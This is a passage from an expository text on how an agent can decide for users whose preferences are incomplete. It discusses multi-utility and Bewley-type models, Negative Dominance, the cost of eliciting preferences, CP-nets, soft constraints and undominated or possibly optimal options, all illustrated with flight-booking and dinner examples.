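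The functions in *U* can represent one person or several. Leonetti mentions a person who is unsure of her future tastes, and also a group whose members must agree before it ranks anything. An agent booking flights for a family could represent the family's preferences by a *U* with one utility function for each member. It would then rank one flight above another only if nobody objected.

### When the facts are uncertain too

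Dubra and colleagues assume that everyone knows the probabilities. Truman Bewley's model covers the opposite case, in which a person knows her tastes but not the odds. It has one utility function *u* and a set Π of probability distributions. In the notation of Nielsen and Rigotti,

*p* ≿ *q* if and only if E_π[u(p)] ≥ E_π[u(q)] for every π in Π.

Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni combined the two models. Their version starts from strict preference, and *p* beats *q* only if its expected utility is strictly higher for every pairing of a utility function from *U* with a distribution from Π. It would not count E as strictly better than D if the set included the weight 0.3.

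A connecting flight shows how the two kinds of gap interact. Flight F scores 0.8 for cheapness. It scores 0.6 for speed if the passenger makes the connection and 0 if she misses it. The alternative is C, which is worth 0.60 at every weight. F's expected utility depends both on the weight and on the chance of missing the connection:

| Weight on cheapness | 10% chance of missing it | 20% chance | 50% chance |
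|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.618 | 0.576 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 0.670 | 0.640 | 0.550 |
| 0.7 | 0.722 | 0.704 | 0.650 |

A user with a weight of exactly 0.5 who thinks the chance of missing the connection is somewhere between 10 and 50 percent cannot rank F against C. This is Bewley's case, and the agent can help by checking airline records. If the records narrow the range to between 10 and 20 percent, F is better. For a user whose weight lies anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the same records leave F and C incomparable, because C is better at a weight of 0.3 and a 20 percent chance. If the chance were below one in seven, however, F would be better at every weight in the range. Facts can therefore make two options comparable even when the user's tastes are part of the reason they weren't, as long as the facts favour one option strongly enough.

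Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose measures for both kinds of gap. The gap in someone's beliefs about the connection can be measured by offering her a choice between a bet that pays a prize if she misses it and a lottery that pays the same prize with a known probability. If she thinks the chance of missing it is between 10 and 50 percent, she will have no strict preference between the two when the lottery's probability is in that range. The gap is 40 percentage points wide, and in Galaabaatar and Karni's model its width does not depend on the size of the prize. The gap in her tastes is the range of sure payments that she cannot rank against a lottery with known odds, and this range does depend on the lottery. They also show that an investor with wider gaps reacts less to changes in security prices and is harder to predict.

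Some preferences remain incomplete however well informed the person is. Karni and Vierø describe a patient choosing between a treatment that should give her 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life and one that should give her 15 more years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 and 13.5, but she might reasonably reject that formula.

### Partial Decision Theory

Bonatti and colleagues instead looked for axioms that directly govern preference gaps when an agent mixes options. Their Partial Decision Theory keeps transitivity but replaces completeness with reflexivity, the weak requirement that every lottery is at least as good as itself. It also keeps three classical axioms about mixtures. First, raising the chance of the better of two lotteries improves the mixture. Second, if each part of one mixture is at least as good as the matching part of another, the whole mixture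 is at least as good. Third, if one of those parts is also strictly better and has some chance of occurring, the whole mixture is strictly better.

These axioms let the agent infer preferences between mixtures from preferences between their parts, but not the reverse, and Bonatti and colleagues thought that this allowed unrealistic preferences. Suppose Bob cannot rank Mary's class against Carl's one-to-one lessons. The axioms still allow him to strictly prefer a lottery with a 70 percent chance of Mary's class and a 30 percent chance of Carl's lessons to a lottery with those chances reversed. But if he cannot compare the lessons, he seems to have no reason to care about the proportions.

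Bonatti and colleagues' answer is Axiom 6. If one mixture is strictly better than another in the same proportions, then at least one component of the first must be strictly better than at least one component of the second. They regard this as a mild demand and say that one could ask for more, for instance that most of the possible draws should favour the better mixture. Axiom 6 holds for every preference relation that satisfies the classical axioms, and also for a relation that ranks nothing.

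Three theorems show what the axioms allow an agent to infer:

- Theorem 1: shifting probability from an outcome to a strictly better one always improves a lottery.
- Theorem 2: if every possible outcome of one lottery is at least as good as every possible outcome of another, the first lottery is at least as good as the second.
- Theorem 3: if every outcome of one lottery is incomparable with, or equal to, every outcome of another, the two lotteries are themselves incomparable or equal.

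The theory leaves many other comparisons open. For example, it allows the cocoa drinker's gap, even though she can rank all three drinks.

Axiom 6 is stronger than Bob's case requires. His two lotteries share a 30 percent chance of each kind of lesson and differ only in the remaining 40 percent, which is Mary's class in one and Carl's lessons in the other. Under the full independence axiom, which works in both directions, Bob can prefer the first lottery only if he prefers Mary's class to Carl's lessons. The multi-utility model satisfies full independence, so it rules out the odd preference without Axiom 6. The two theories differ when the agent mixes incomparable options and compares the mixture with a third option.

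### A coin toss between A and B

Suppose flight C sells out, leaving A, B and D. A higher weight on cheapness raises A's utility by as much as it lowers B's, so a fair coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 0.55 at every weight. D's utility is 0.50, so in the multi-utility model the user strictly prefers the coin toss to D.

Yet she doesn't prefer A or B to D, because each is incomparable with D. If we treat D as a coin toss between D and D, Axiom 6 rules out preferring the A–B toss to D. By Theorem 3, the toss and D must be incomparable or equal. The same problem arises in reverse if C is still on sale. The multi-utility model ranks C above the toss, even though C is not strictly better than either A or B.

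Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, studied this conflict in general. Under Negative Dominance, a principle close to Axiom 6, one lottery can be strictly better than another only if some outcome of the first is strictly better than some outcome of the second. Lederman's example is a consumer with no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges. She could give up two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges, but she prefers neither swap to what she has, nor what she has to either swap. A coin toss between the swaps gives her, on average, one more of each fruit, but she will get the result of only one swap.

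Lederman's main proof shows that the trouble arises even without a weighted sum of scores, and a version of it applies to flights. This version assumes that the user is neutral about risk when only one score varies. It starts with D, which scores 0.5 on both cheapness and speed. Each pair of scores lists cheapness first.

1. A coin toss between (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5) varies only in cheapness and averages out to D, so she finds it exactly as good as D. The same goes for a toss between (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.1), which varies only in speed.
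2. A coin toss to decide which of these two tosses to take is then also as good as D. It gives each of the four flights a one-in-four chance.
3. Improve two of the four. Raise the speed of (0.1, 0.5) to make it (0.1, 0.9), and raise the cheapness of (0.5, 0.1) to make it (0.9, 0.1). The new lottery is strictly better than D.
4. Now regroup the flights. Two of them have a cheapness of 0.9 and speeds of 0.5 and 0.1, so a toss between those two is as good as (0.9, 0.3). A toss between the other two is as good as (0.3, 0.9).
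5. A coin toss between (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) is therefore strictly better than D.

Neither of those last two flights beats D, since each is worth only 0.48 at one end of the range of weights. The conclusion therefore contradicts Negative Dominance.

The argument uses only the direction of independence that runs from parts to mixtures, which Partial Decision Theory also includes, so an agent that adopts that theory still faces the argument. If the agent accepts Axiom 6 and these gaps in the user's preferences, it has to deny that she could be neutral about risk in a single score. That is hard to believe, and denying it may not be enough to avoid the problem, because Lederman proves a similar result that allows for caution about risk and for diminishing returns to each good.

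### Which principle should give way?

Lederman proposes keeping Negative Dominance and weakening independence. In his theory, an agent values a lottery at its average scores only if it can compare all of the lottery's outcomes with one another. A coin toss between A and B averages 0.55 on both scores, and so does a toss between an excellent flight that scores 0.9 on both and a terrible one that scores 0.2 on both. Lederman thinks a person could sensibly prefer the second toss to D without preferring the first toss to D, because the excellent flight beats D and neither A nor B does.

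Under Lederman's theory, a user may find each of two gambles exactly as good as D and yet not find a coin toss between them as good as D, which blocks the second step of the argument above. People who violate independence in the familiar experiments often do so because they value security, but Lederman sees no way to apply that explanation here. He also found no simple formula for making choices with his theory, which makes it harder to program.

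Lederman shows that independence and Negative Dominance no longer conflict if the set of utility functions is enlarged to include every function that never falls when cheapness or speed rises. But the agent would then go back to ranking one flight above another only when it is at least as good on both scores, without using anything it had learned about the user's weights.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue for Negative Dominance by imagining someone who knows all the odds and whose preferences match the true value of every outcome. If no possible outcome of one lottery is better than any possible outcome of another, it is hard to see what reason could require her to choose the first.

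Negative Dominance is weaker than a principle Caspar Hare discussed, which compares lotteries state by state. Suppose one voucher gives the user a slightly improved flight A if a coin lands heads and a slightly improved flight B if it lands tails. Another gives her the old B on heads and the old A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she cannot rank the two flights the vouchers give her, so the state-by-state principle forbids her to prefer the first voucher. But the first voucher offers improved versions of the same two flights with the same chances, and almost every theory of choice would recommend it. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer it because she prefers the improved A to the old A.

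Negative Dominance has awkward implications of its own when an agent acts for two people. In an example adapted from Tarsney and colleagues, both members of a couple have the range of weights from 0.3 to 0.7. Under the first plan, a coin toss decides which of them gets A and which gets B. Under the second, both get the improved A if the coin lands heads, and both get B if it lands tails. Each traveller has a better prospect under the second plan, since an even chance of the improved A replaces an even chance of the old one. Yet every outcome of the first plan is incomparable with every outcome of the second, so Negative Dominance implies that the second plan is not better.

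Tarsney and colleagues use cases like this to argue against incomparability itself. They think the most natural response for those who want to keep incomparability is to give up Negative Dominance, especially if incomparability is a kind of indeterminacy between several complete rankings. The multi-utility model fits that view of incomparability because each function in the set represents one of the rankings.

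### What this means for an agent that can randomise

If the range of weights reflects what the agent has not learned about the user, the case for the multi-utility answer is strong. She has some exact weight, and the toss has a higher expected utility than D whatever that weight is. An agent that followed Axiom 6 would have to ignore something it knows about her.

The result depends on her attitude to risk. If her exact weight is 0.3, the toss gives her either 0.41 or 0.69, and a cautious traveller might prefer D's certain 0.50. She would have to be quite cautious to do so. Even if her utility were minus one divided by the square of the score, the toss would be worth as much to her as a certain 0.498, just below D. An agent that knows only how a user trades off price and speed doesn't know her attitude to risk, so it should not assume that average scores determine her preference.

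If she has no exact weight, the toss is harder to defend. Once the coin has landed, the agent has booked a flight that she does not prefer to D. It can explain why the toss was a good gamble, but not why she should have this flight rather than D.

In practice, an agent can often choose an option that both theories permit. With A, B and D on sale, it can book A or B outright, because no other option or mixture is better than either flight at every weight. When C is available, it can also book C. Choosing at random from the shortlist of A, B and C would not satisfy both theories, even though booking any one of them would. An equal chance of each has an expected utility of about 0.57, so in the multi-utility model the agent would do better by booking C, whatever the user's weight.

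But an agent that never tosses a coin may still face the problem. An airline might sell a fare that puts the passenger on A or B with even odds, when the only other flight left is D. The multi-utility model ranks the fare above D, while Axiom 6 leaves the choice open. Unless the agent knows both that the user has a definite weight and how she feels about risk, it has good reason to describe the fare to her and let her choose.

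## What does a complete ranking cost, and what is cheaper to ask for?

The flight agent started with a range for the weight the user puts on a low fare. If it got that range by asking her, she had to put time and effort into answering. How much depends on what the agent needs to find out and what it assumes about her preferences before it asks.

### Counting comparisons

Suppose the agent assumes only that the user can rank all the options without ties, and asks her to compare two at a time. Ten options have 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders. Each answer splits the remaining orders into two groups and eliminates one. In the worst case it never eliminates the larger group, so at least half the orders remain. Twenty-one answers can distinguish at most 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) orders, which is too few. Twenty-two can distinguish up to about 4.2 million, so the agent needs at least 22 comparisons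 in the worst case.

By the same reasoning, ranking *n* options takes at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons, rounded up. *Sorting as Gradient Flow on the Permutohedron* (2025) illustrates this with a tree of questions for three items. The items have six possible orders, but two questions have only four possible sets of answers, so the agent needs three questions.

The bound is close to what an agent can achieve. Stober and Weiß (2022) note in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* that a method from 1959 matches it for up to 11 items. They proved by computer search that 16 items need 46 comparisons, one more than the bound. Merge sort, which is simpler and combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs a few more, according to a formula on MathWorld.

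Finding only the best option takes far fewer comparisons than ranking them all. Each comparison produces one loser, and every option except the best must lose at least once, so finding the best of 1,000 options takes 999 comparisons.

| Options | Comparisons to find the best | Least to rank all (worst case) | Merge sort (worst case) | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 22 | 25 | 45 |
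| 36 (Alice's phones) | 35 | 139 | 153 | 630 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 8,530 | 8,977 | 499,500 |
| 1,024 (ten yes/no features) | 1,023 | 8,770 | 9,217 | 523,776 |

The practised subjects in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment took about eight seconds per decision. At that pace, ranking ten options takes about three minutes, finding the best of 1,000 takes more than two hours, and ranking all 1,000 takes about 19 hours.

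Real gaps in the user's preferences can increase the number of questions further. Transitivity lets the agent infer some answers from others, which accounts for most of the reduction in questions compared with asking about every pair. If the user cannot rank any of the 1,000 options against any other, the agent can confirm this only by asking about all 499,500 pairs. So a partial order doesn't always take fewer questions to obtain than a complete ranking. It takes fewer if the agent stops asking early or knows something about how the user's preferences are structured.

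Such knowledge can reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank the four flights. Stober and Weiß use the fact that *r* comparisons cannot complete a partial order with more than 2ʳ completions. The order that places only C above D has twelve completions, so an agent that stored nothing else would need at least four more comparisons. An agent that also stored the range of weights would have only four possible rankings left, and could find the right one with two questions, by asking the user to choose between A and B and then between her choice and C.

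### Asking for numbers

An agent can't learn how the user feels about risk by asking her to compare sure options. It can learn this with a standard gamble, the kind of question Aumann's cocoa drinker faced. The agent describes a sure option and a lottery between the user's best and worst options, then asks what chance of the best would make the two equally good to her. That chance is the sure option's utility on a scale from 0 to 1.

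Ten options need eight standard gambles, since the best and worst already have utilities of 1 and 0, but naming an exact probability is harder than picking one of two options. The agent could instead offer her a lottery with a 50 percent chance of the best option, then 25 or 75 percent depending on her answer, and so on. Seven choices narrow the utility to within 0.01, so ten options take 56 choices, compared with 22 to rank them. The method also assumes that the user has an exact probability in mind, which the cocoa drinker may not.

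In their tutorial *Preference Handling*, Brafman and Domshlak distinguish online shoppers, who will give a system little time or information, from people with complex decisions that call for a professional analyst. They recommend utility functions for people with complex decisions. An online shopper is unlikely to answer questions about 56 lotteries.

### When each answer takes work

A question can also take a lot of work to answer because the user has to do research first. Parkes (2005), in *Auction design with costly preference elicitation*, considers software agents that bid for people who know only roughly what an item is worth to them. One example is the London bus network, where private operators bid for contracts to run routes. An operator that runs neighbouring routes may be able to share spare buses and depots, so running two routes together can cost less than running them separately.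 To describe its costs fully, the operator would have to price every combination of routes. Ten routes have 1,023 combinations, and for a network of 800 routes the number of combinations has 241 digits.

Parkes writes that London therefore held auctions over several rounds, so that operators could refine their bids as they learned about their rivals'. But in *Auctioning Bus Routes* (2004), which Parkes cites for this, Cantillon and Pesendorfer instead describe a sealed-bid auction every two or three weeks, with an average of 3.77 routes in each. Offering a few routes at a time kept the number of combinations down, though Cantillon and Pesendorfer suggest that London kept the auctions small partly to attract smaller operators.

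Even then, few operators priced every combination. In auctions of two routes, 18 percent of bidders priced each route and offered a discount for the pair. With three routes, a full set required seven prices, and 3 percent of bidders supplied them all. With four routes, it required fifteen, and no bidder supplied them all. Effort may not be the only reason, because the rules treated bids on separate routes as a bid for the combination at the total price. An operator with no discount to offer therefore had no need to submit a separate bid for the combination.

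A rising price can make exact answers unnecessary. In Parkes's example, three people want an item. The first knows it is worth between 2 and 7 to her, the second exactly 8, and the third between 11 and 15. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each does best by bidding her exact value, so the first and third must work theirs out. If the price rises openly instead, their agents can bid using only these ranges. By the time the price is just above 8, the first two have dropped out and the third wins.

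Similarly, an agent shopping at a fixed price needs to know only whether the item is worth more than the price. Parkes works through a case where the price is 5, each question costs the user 0.05, and each answer halves the range of possible values. The agent should buy without asking if the range is 4 to 7, and decline without asking if it is 4.5 to 5.3. It may be wrong in either case, but the expected loss is smaller than the cost of finding out. It should ask only when the range is as wide as 3 to 8.

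Parkes also simulated auctions with up to 100 bidders. When questions were expensive and there were 20 or more bidders, each bidder in the sealed-bid auction had too little chance of winning to justify even one question. The rising-price auction generally did at least as well as the sealed-bid auction and a fixed price, because it directed questions towards the people who valued the item most. These results depend on rules of thumb that Parkes gave the agents because their best strategies were too hard to work out. Hudson and Sandholm, in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, found a similar benefit when bidders can bid on bundles. As the number of items grew, selective questioning collected a vanishing fraction of the information that a conventional auction would. The total grows exponentially, though, so even a small fraction can require many questions.

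### All else being equal

People often have a preference about one feature that applies to many products at once. A ceteris paribus statement records such a preference. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave the example of telling his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He meant that he would prefer the round table if both had the same height, wood, price and so on, not that every round table was better than every square one. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) quote the example in *CP-nets* and argue that people find such statements natural.

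A user prefers *x* to *x*′ ceteris paribus if she prefers an option with *x* to an otherwise identical option with *x*′, whatever the other features are. With ten yes/no features, one such statement ranks 512 pairs of options. If the features are independent, meaning that her preference about each never depends on the others, ten answers, one per feature, identify the best of the 1,024 options.

Ten answers leave most of the ranking open, however. The agent can rank one option above another only if the first is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. That holds for 3¹⁰ − 2¹⁰, or 58,025, of the 523,776 pairs, about 11 percent. *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with three features. The option with all three good values is best, but the agent cannot rank the three options that each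 lack one against each other.

Alice does better, because her features have more values and she can rank the values of each. Sorting three systems, four colours and three brands separately takes at most 3 + 5 + 3 = 11 comparisons, while ranking all 36 phones takes at least 139. Her 11 answers determine the order of 324 of the 630 pairs of phones, slightly more than half.

All this requires independence, which can fail even for ordinary products. Brafman and Domshlak describe a car buyer who always prefers to pay less, whatever the brand, but who prefers a Toyota to a BMW among cheap cars and a BMW to a Toyota among expensive ones. Because her brand preference depends on the price, she would have no correct answer if an agent asked which brand she preferred, all else being equal.

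### Building a small CP-net

A CP-net, or conditional preference network, handles such cases by recording what each preference depends on. It is a graph with one node for each feature. An arrow runs from one feature to another if the user's preference about the second depends on the value of the first. The first feature is then called a parent of the second. Each feature has a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values.

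An agent could build one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples by asking a diner about her evening meal:

1. It asks about the main course. She prefers meat to fish, whatever else is on the menu. This takes one answer.
2. It asks about the soup. She says it depends on the main course, because she doesn't want two fish dishes. With meat she prefers fish soup, and with fish she prefers vegetable soup. This takes two answers.
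3. It asks about the wine. She says it depends only on the soup. With fish soup she prefers white, and with vegetable soup she prefers red. This takes two more answers.

| Feature | Depends on | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | Nothing | Meat over fish |
| Soup | Main course | With meat: fish soup over vegetable. With fish: vegetable soup over fish |
| Wine | Soup | With fish soup: white over red. With vegetable soup: red over white |

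To rank two dinners, the agent looks for a series of single changes that leads from one to the other, each of which improves the dinner according to the table. For example, it can start with the fish course, vegetable soup and white wine. Vegetable soup goes better with red, so changing the wine is an improvement. Changing the fish to meat is another. By transitivity, meat with vegetable soup and red wine is better than the dinner it started with. Applying every possible improvement to all eight dinners gives this order, from best to worst:

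| Position | Main course | Soup | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meat | Fish | White |
| 2 | Meat | Fish | Red |
| 3 | Meat | Vegetable | Red |
| 4, unranked against each other | Meat | Vegetable | White |
| 4, unranked against each other | Fish | Vegetable | Red |
| 6 | Fish | Vegetable | White |
| 7 | Fish | Fish | White |
| 8 | Fish | Fish | Red |

Five answers determine the order of 27 of the 28 pairs, and a sixth, about the two dinners in fourth place, would complete the ranking. Sorting eight dinners without the net can take 16 comparisons.

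Of the two unranked dinners, the first has the right main course, meat, but the wrong soup for it and the wrong wine for that soup. The second has the wrong main course, but its soup suits that course and its wine suits the soup. No series of improvements leads from either dinner to the other, so some completions rank the first higher and others the second.

Conditional preferences rank more pairs than independent ones would. With three independent features, nine of the 28 pairs would have stayed unranked. Boutilier and colleagues explain that a fault in a parent feature always counts for more than a single fault in a feature that depends on it. The diner never said that the main course mattered more than the soup, but this follows from her first answer, that she prefers meat to fish whatever the soup and wine.

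That first answer is also the part of the net most likely to be wrong. Someone who says she prefers meat may be imagining each main course with the soup that suits it. If she would rather have fish with vegetable soup than meat with vegetable soup, her preference about the main course depends on the soup, but the agent has recorded it as unconditional. The agent could check by asking her to compare those two meals.

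The user also has to answer more questions when their preference about one feature depends on others. If all features are yes/no, a feature that depends on two others requires four answers, and one that depends on nine requires 512. A net of ten features that each depend on at most two others requires at most 40.

### What the computer has to do

The agent can find the best option in time proportional to the number of features if the net is acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a feature back to itself. It gives each feature without parents its preferred value, then works down the graph, choosing the preferred value of each feature given its parents' values. If some values are already fixed, it keeps them and fills in the rest. For instance, when the restaurant runs out of fish soup, the best remaining dinner is meat with vegetable soup and red wine.

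However, a shopping agent usually chooses from a list of products, and the ideal combination may not be on it. Boutilier and colleagues show that an agent can quickly sort any list into an order that agrees with the net. No product on the list can dominate the first product in that order, so the agent can quickly find one undominated product. To find every undominated product, it must test whether one product dominates another, which can be much harder.

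This is difficult because a series of improvements may have to change something and later change it back. For example, a dinner of meat, fish soup and red wine is better than one of fish, fish soup and white wine, and the two differ only in the main course and the wine. But red wine is worse than white with fish soup, so the agent cannot start from the second dinner by changing the wine. If it starts by changing the main course, it reaches the best dinner of all, which no further change can improve. It has to switch to vegetable soup, change the wine to red, change the main course to meat, and then switch back to fish soup. In large nets, the number of possible sequences can become enormous.

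How hard the test is depends on the shape of the net:

| Net (yes/no features) | Testing whether one option beats another |
|---|---|
| Tree, with at most one parent per feature | Easy: time grows with the square of the number of features |
| Acyclic, with at most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| Acyclic in general | NP-hard |
| Any net, including those with cycles | PSPACE-complete |

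Boutilier and colleagues proved the first two results, and the third follows because the general case includes the second. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved the last in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*. No known method is fast on every case of an NP-complete problem. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder.

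These results describe the worst case as nets grow. A net with ten yes/no features has only 1,024 options and 5,120 possible single-feature changes, which a computer can search almost instantly, but a net with forty features has more than a trillion options.

A feature with many values can require a large table even when there are few features. In *More-or-Less CP-Networks*, Yaman and desJardins (2012) describe an online trader whose preferred payment method depends on a price between $1 and $1,000. A table with a row for each dollar amount would need 1,000 rows, but two are enough because the trader prefers a cheque up to $50 and a card above that. They show that testing whether one outcome is preferred to another is no harder than with yes/no features if, for every feature, the user prefers either higher or lower values and only one threshold affects preferences about other features. Their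 format suits a scheduling agent whose user prefers earlier meetings, in the conference room before noon and in her office afterwards.

### Preferences that depend on each other

An acyclic net cannot represent some simple preferences. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who also prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white. Each preference depends on the other, so the graph has a cycle. These preferences are coherent, and meat with red wine and fish with white wine are both undominated. But some other nets with cycles are contradictory, and Goldsmith and colleagues show that checking for contradictions is also PSPACE-complete. The agent could avoid the cycle by treating the main course and wine as a single feature with four values, but it would then have to ask about more combinations.

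Recording indifference can create a contradiction. Suppose this diner says she has no preference between meat and fish, and the agent records them as equally good, all else being equal. She prefers meat with red to meat with white, which the agent now treats as equal to fish with white. She prefers fish with white to fish with red, which the agent treats as equal to meat with red. Meat with red is therefore better than itself. The agent can avoid this contradiction by leaving meat and fish unranked, which Goldsmith and colleagues allow as an empty entry in a more general version of the format.

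### Recording trade-offs

Alice prefers a phone with her third-choice brand and favourite operating system to one with her second choice of both. A ceteris paribus statement about a single feature can't express this, because the two phones differ in both brand and system. The same is true of the flights, where the right choice depends on how much speed the user would give up for a lower fare.

An additive utility function can record it. It gives each value of each feature a number and adds them up. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the numbers for Alice's two favourite systems, and *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ those for her three brands, her preference means that *s*₁ + *b*₃ > *s*₂ + *b*₂. Her other stated preference, for her favourite brand with her second-choice system over her second-choice brand with her favourite system, means that *b*₁ + *s*₂ > *b*₂ + *s*₁. Together,

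*b*₁ − *b*₂ > *s*₁ − *s*₂ > *b*₂ − *b*₃.

She values the step from her second-choice brand to her favourite more than the step between the two systems, and the step between the systems more than the step from her third-choice brand to her second. The agent does not need to know how much each step is worth. These two answers rank another 40 pairs of phones, bringing the total to 364 of 630.

The flight agent's range of weights is the same kind of record. If the agent started with no limits on *w* and the user said she preferred C to A, it could infer that *w* is below 4/7. If she also preferred C to B, *w* must be above 3/7. C is then the best of the four flights at every remaining weight.

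Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, apply this method to more complicated utility functions. Each comparison the user makes becomes a linear inequality on the weights, and the agent keeps every utility function whose weights satisfy all the inequalities. They argue that comparing whole options is often easier than discussing features. Most people can say which of two films they preferred without knowing who designed the costumes. But people may contradict themselves, and then there may be no weights that satisfy every inequality. Ha and Haddawy leave open how an agent should decide which comparison to drop.

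Additive utility requires a stronger form of independence than ceteris paribus statements do, and it fails when features are useful only in combination. Suppose a traveller can work on a flight only if it has both Wi-Fi and a power socket. One airline has both on 40 percent of its planes and neither on the rest. Another has only Wi-Fi on half its planes and only sockets on the other half. An additive function ranks the second airline higher because each feature is more likely to be available there, but the traveller could never work on its planes.

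Ha and Haddawy's functions can represent her preferences by including a term for the combination. For two features with utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂, the total is

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + *k*₁₂*u*₁*u*₂.

The number of coefficients roughly doubles with each added feature, reaching 1,023 for ten features. Analysts reportedly usually give up on measuring them when there are more than three features. Even this formula cannot represent the car buyer's preferences, because it still assumes that her preference between brands never reverses when the price changes. A CP-net can record her preferences from three answers, and it ranks all four kinds of car.

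### Leaving some scores blank

An agent can also work with numerical scores when some of them are missing. In *Elicitation Strategies for Soft Constraint Problems with Missing Preferences*, Gelain, Pini and colleagues use soft constraints, which give a score to each value or combination of values instead of allowing or forbidding it. They mark missing scores with question marks. A completion fills in all the missing scores. A solution is necessarily optimal if it is best in every completion and possibly optimal if it is best in at least one.

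In their example, a travel agency plans a couple's honeymoon. The couple can go to the Maldives or the Caribbean, by plane or by ship, and stay in a standard room, a suite or a bungalow. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a trip's value is its lowest score. Flying to the Maldives and staying in a bungalow has scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, so its value is 0.2. If the couple takes a standard room instead, the first three scores stay the same but the last is missing, so the trip's value is at most 0.7.

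Six scores are missing. Nine of the 12 trips are possibly optimal and none is necessarily optimal. But no trip can score above 0.7, so if the couple give a standard room in the Maldives 0.7 or more, the agency can book that trip without asking for the other five.

Gelain and colleagues tested many questioning strategies on randomly generated problems, and the best needed as little as 10 percent of the missing scores. They also measured the user's effort separately from the number of answers. If an agent asks for the lowest of five missing scores, the user gives one number but may have to think about all five. Any count of questions, including the comparisons in the first table, may not reflect the user's effort, since comparing two houses takes more thought than comparing two kettles.

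Taking the lowest score means a strength in one feature never makes up for a weakness in another. Two trips with a lowest score of 0.7 count as equal, even if one is better in every other respect. Gelain and colleagues also consider a version that adds up costs, which allows trade-offs but brings back the assumption that each constraint contributes separately to the total.

Both versions assume that users know their missing scores, or can work them out, but haven't supplied them. A couple who cannot decide how much they would like a suite in the Caribbean have no score to give. The agency could still rule out the three trips to the Maldives by ship, which would not be best whatever the missing scores were, and show the couple the other nine.

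## How should an agent choose when it cannot rank the best options?

Like the flight agent with A, B and C, the travel agency with nine honeymoons left has ruled out what it can and still doesn't know which option the user would like best. More questions might settle it, but at some point the agent has to choose using the information it has. Salo and Hämäläinen's *Preference Programming* reviews methods that combine dominance with a further decision rule in such cases. The usual rules lead to the same booking when all four flights are on sale, but to different bookings when C sells out.

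### Handing back the undominated options

An agent can discard every dominated option and return the rest. For the flights, that removes D. In a longer list, the number of options removed depends mainly on the number of features.

Suppose the agent knows nothing about trade-offs, so one option dominates another only by being at least as good on every feature and better on one. Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz (2005), in *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets*, give the expected number of undominated options when the features are independent and ties are rare. With two features, sort the options from best to worst on the first. The tenth option is then undominated only if it beats the previous nine on the second feature, which has a one in ten chance. For 1,000 options the expected number is therefore

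1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5.

Each extra feature repeats the same step. If *H*(*k*, *n*) is the expected number for *k* features and *n* options, then *H*(1, *n*) = 1 and

*H*(*k*, *n*) = *H*(*k* − 1, 1)/1 + *H*(*k* − 1, 2)/2 + … + *H*(*k* − 1, *n*)/*n*.

| Independent features | Expected undominated options out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

A shortlist of seven flights is usable, but one of 76 is too long. With 20 features, the agent would discard only about one of 1,000 options. *From Gaussian to stable and back* (Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chance of one random option being at least as good as another on every feature, and so dominating it, halves with each feature added. Dominated options disappear once the number of features passes about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of the number of options,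 which is just under 20 for 1,000 options.

Real lists can be shorter or longer than this. Godfrey and colleagues note that repeated values, such as many flights at the same fare, reduce the count. But Shang and Kitsuregawa (2013) point out that in real data, an option that is better on one feature tends to be worse on another, which makes estimates that assume independent features misleading. Cheap flights are often slow, and if every cheaper flight were also slower, all 1,000 would be undominated.

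Even rough knowledge of the user's trade-offs makes the list much shorter. If both scores vary evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows *w* is between 0.3 and 0.7 keeps fewer than two flights out of 1,000 on average, instead of seven.

### Best for certain, or best for all the agent knows

Like the travel agency, the flight agent can check whether an option is necessarily optimal (best under every completion) or only possibly optimal (best under at least one). It does this by checking every weight in its range instead of every completion. None of the four flights is necessarily optimal for weights from 0.3 to 0.7. If the agent knew that *w* was between 0.45 and 0.55, C would be necessarily optimal, and the agent could book it without knowing whether the user prefers A or B.

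As Gelain and colleagues point out, a possibly optimal option always exists, but there may be no necessarily optimal one. For problems like the honeymoon, they found a quick way to check whether there is one. The agency fills in every missing score with the worst possible value and finds the best trip's score, then repeats this with the best possible value. As long as the first result is above zero, a necessarily optimal trip exists only if the two results are equal. Here they are 0.2 and 0.7, so no trip is guaranteed to be the best yet. The flight agent need only check whether the same flight is best at both ends of its range of weights.

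Possible optimality can also shorten the list, because an undominated option need not be best at any weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) suggests imagining each utility function as a member of a committee. Suppose one member ranks three options first, second and third, and another ranks them in the reverse order. No option beats the middle one in both rankings, so it is undominated, but neither member would choose it.

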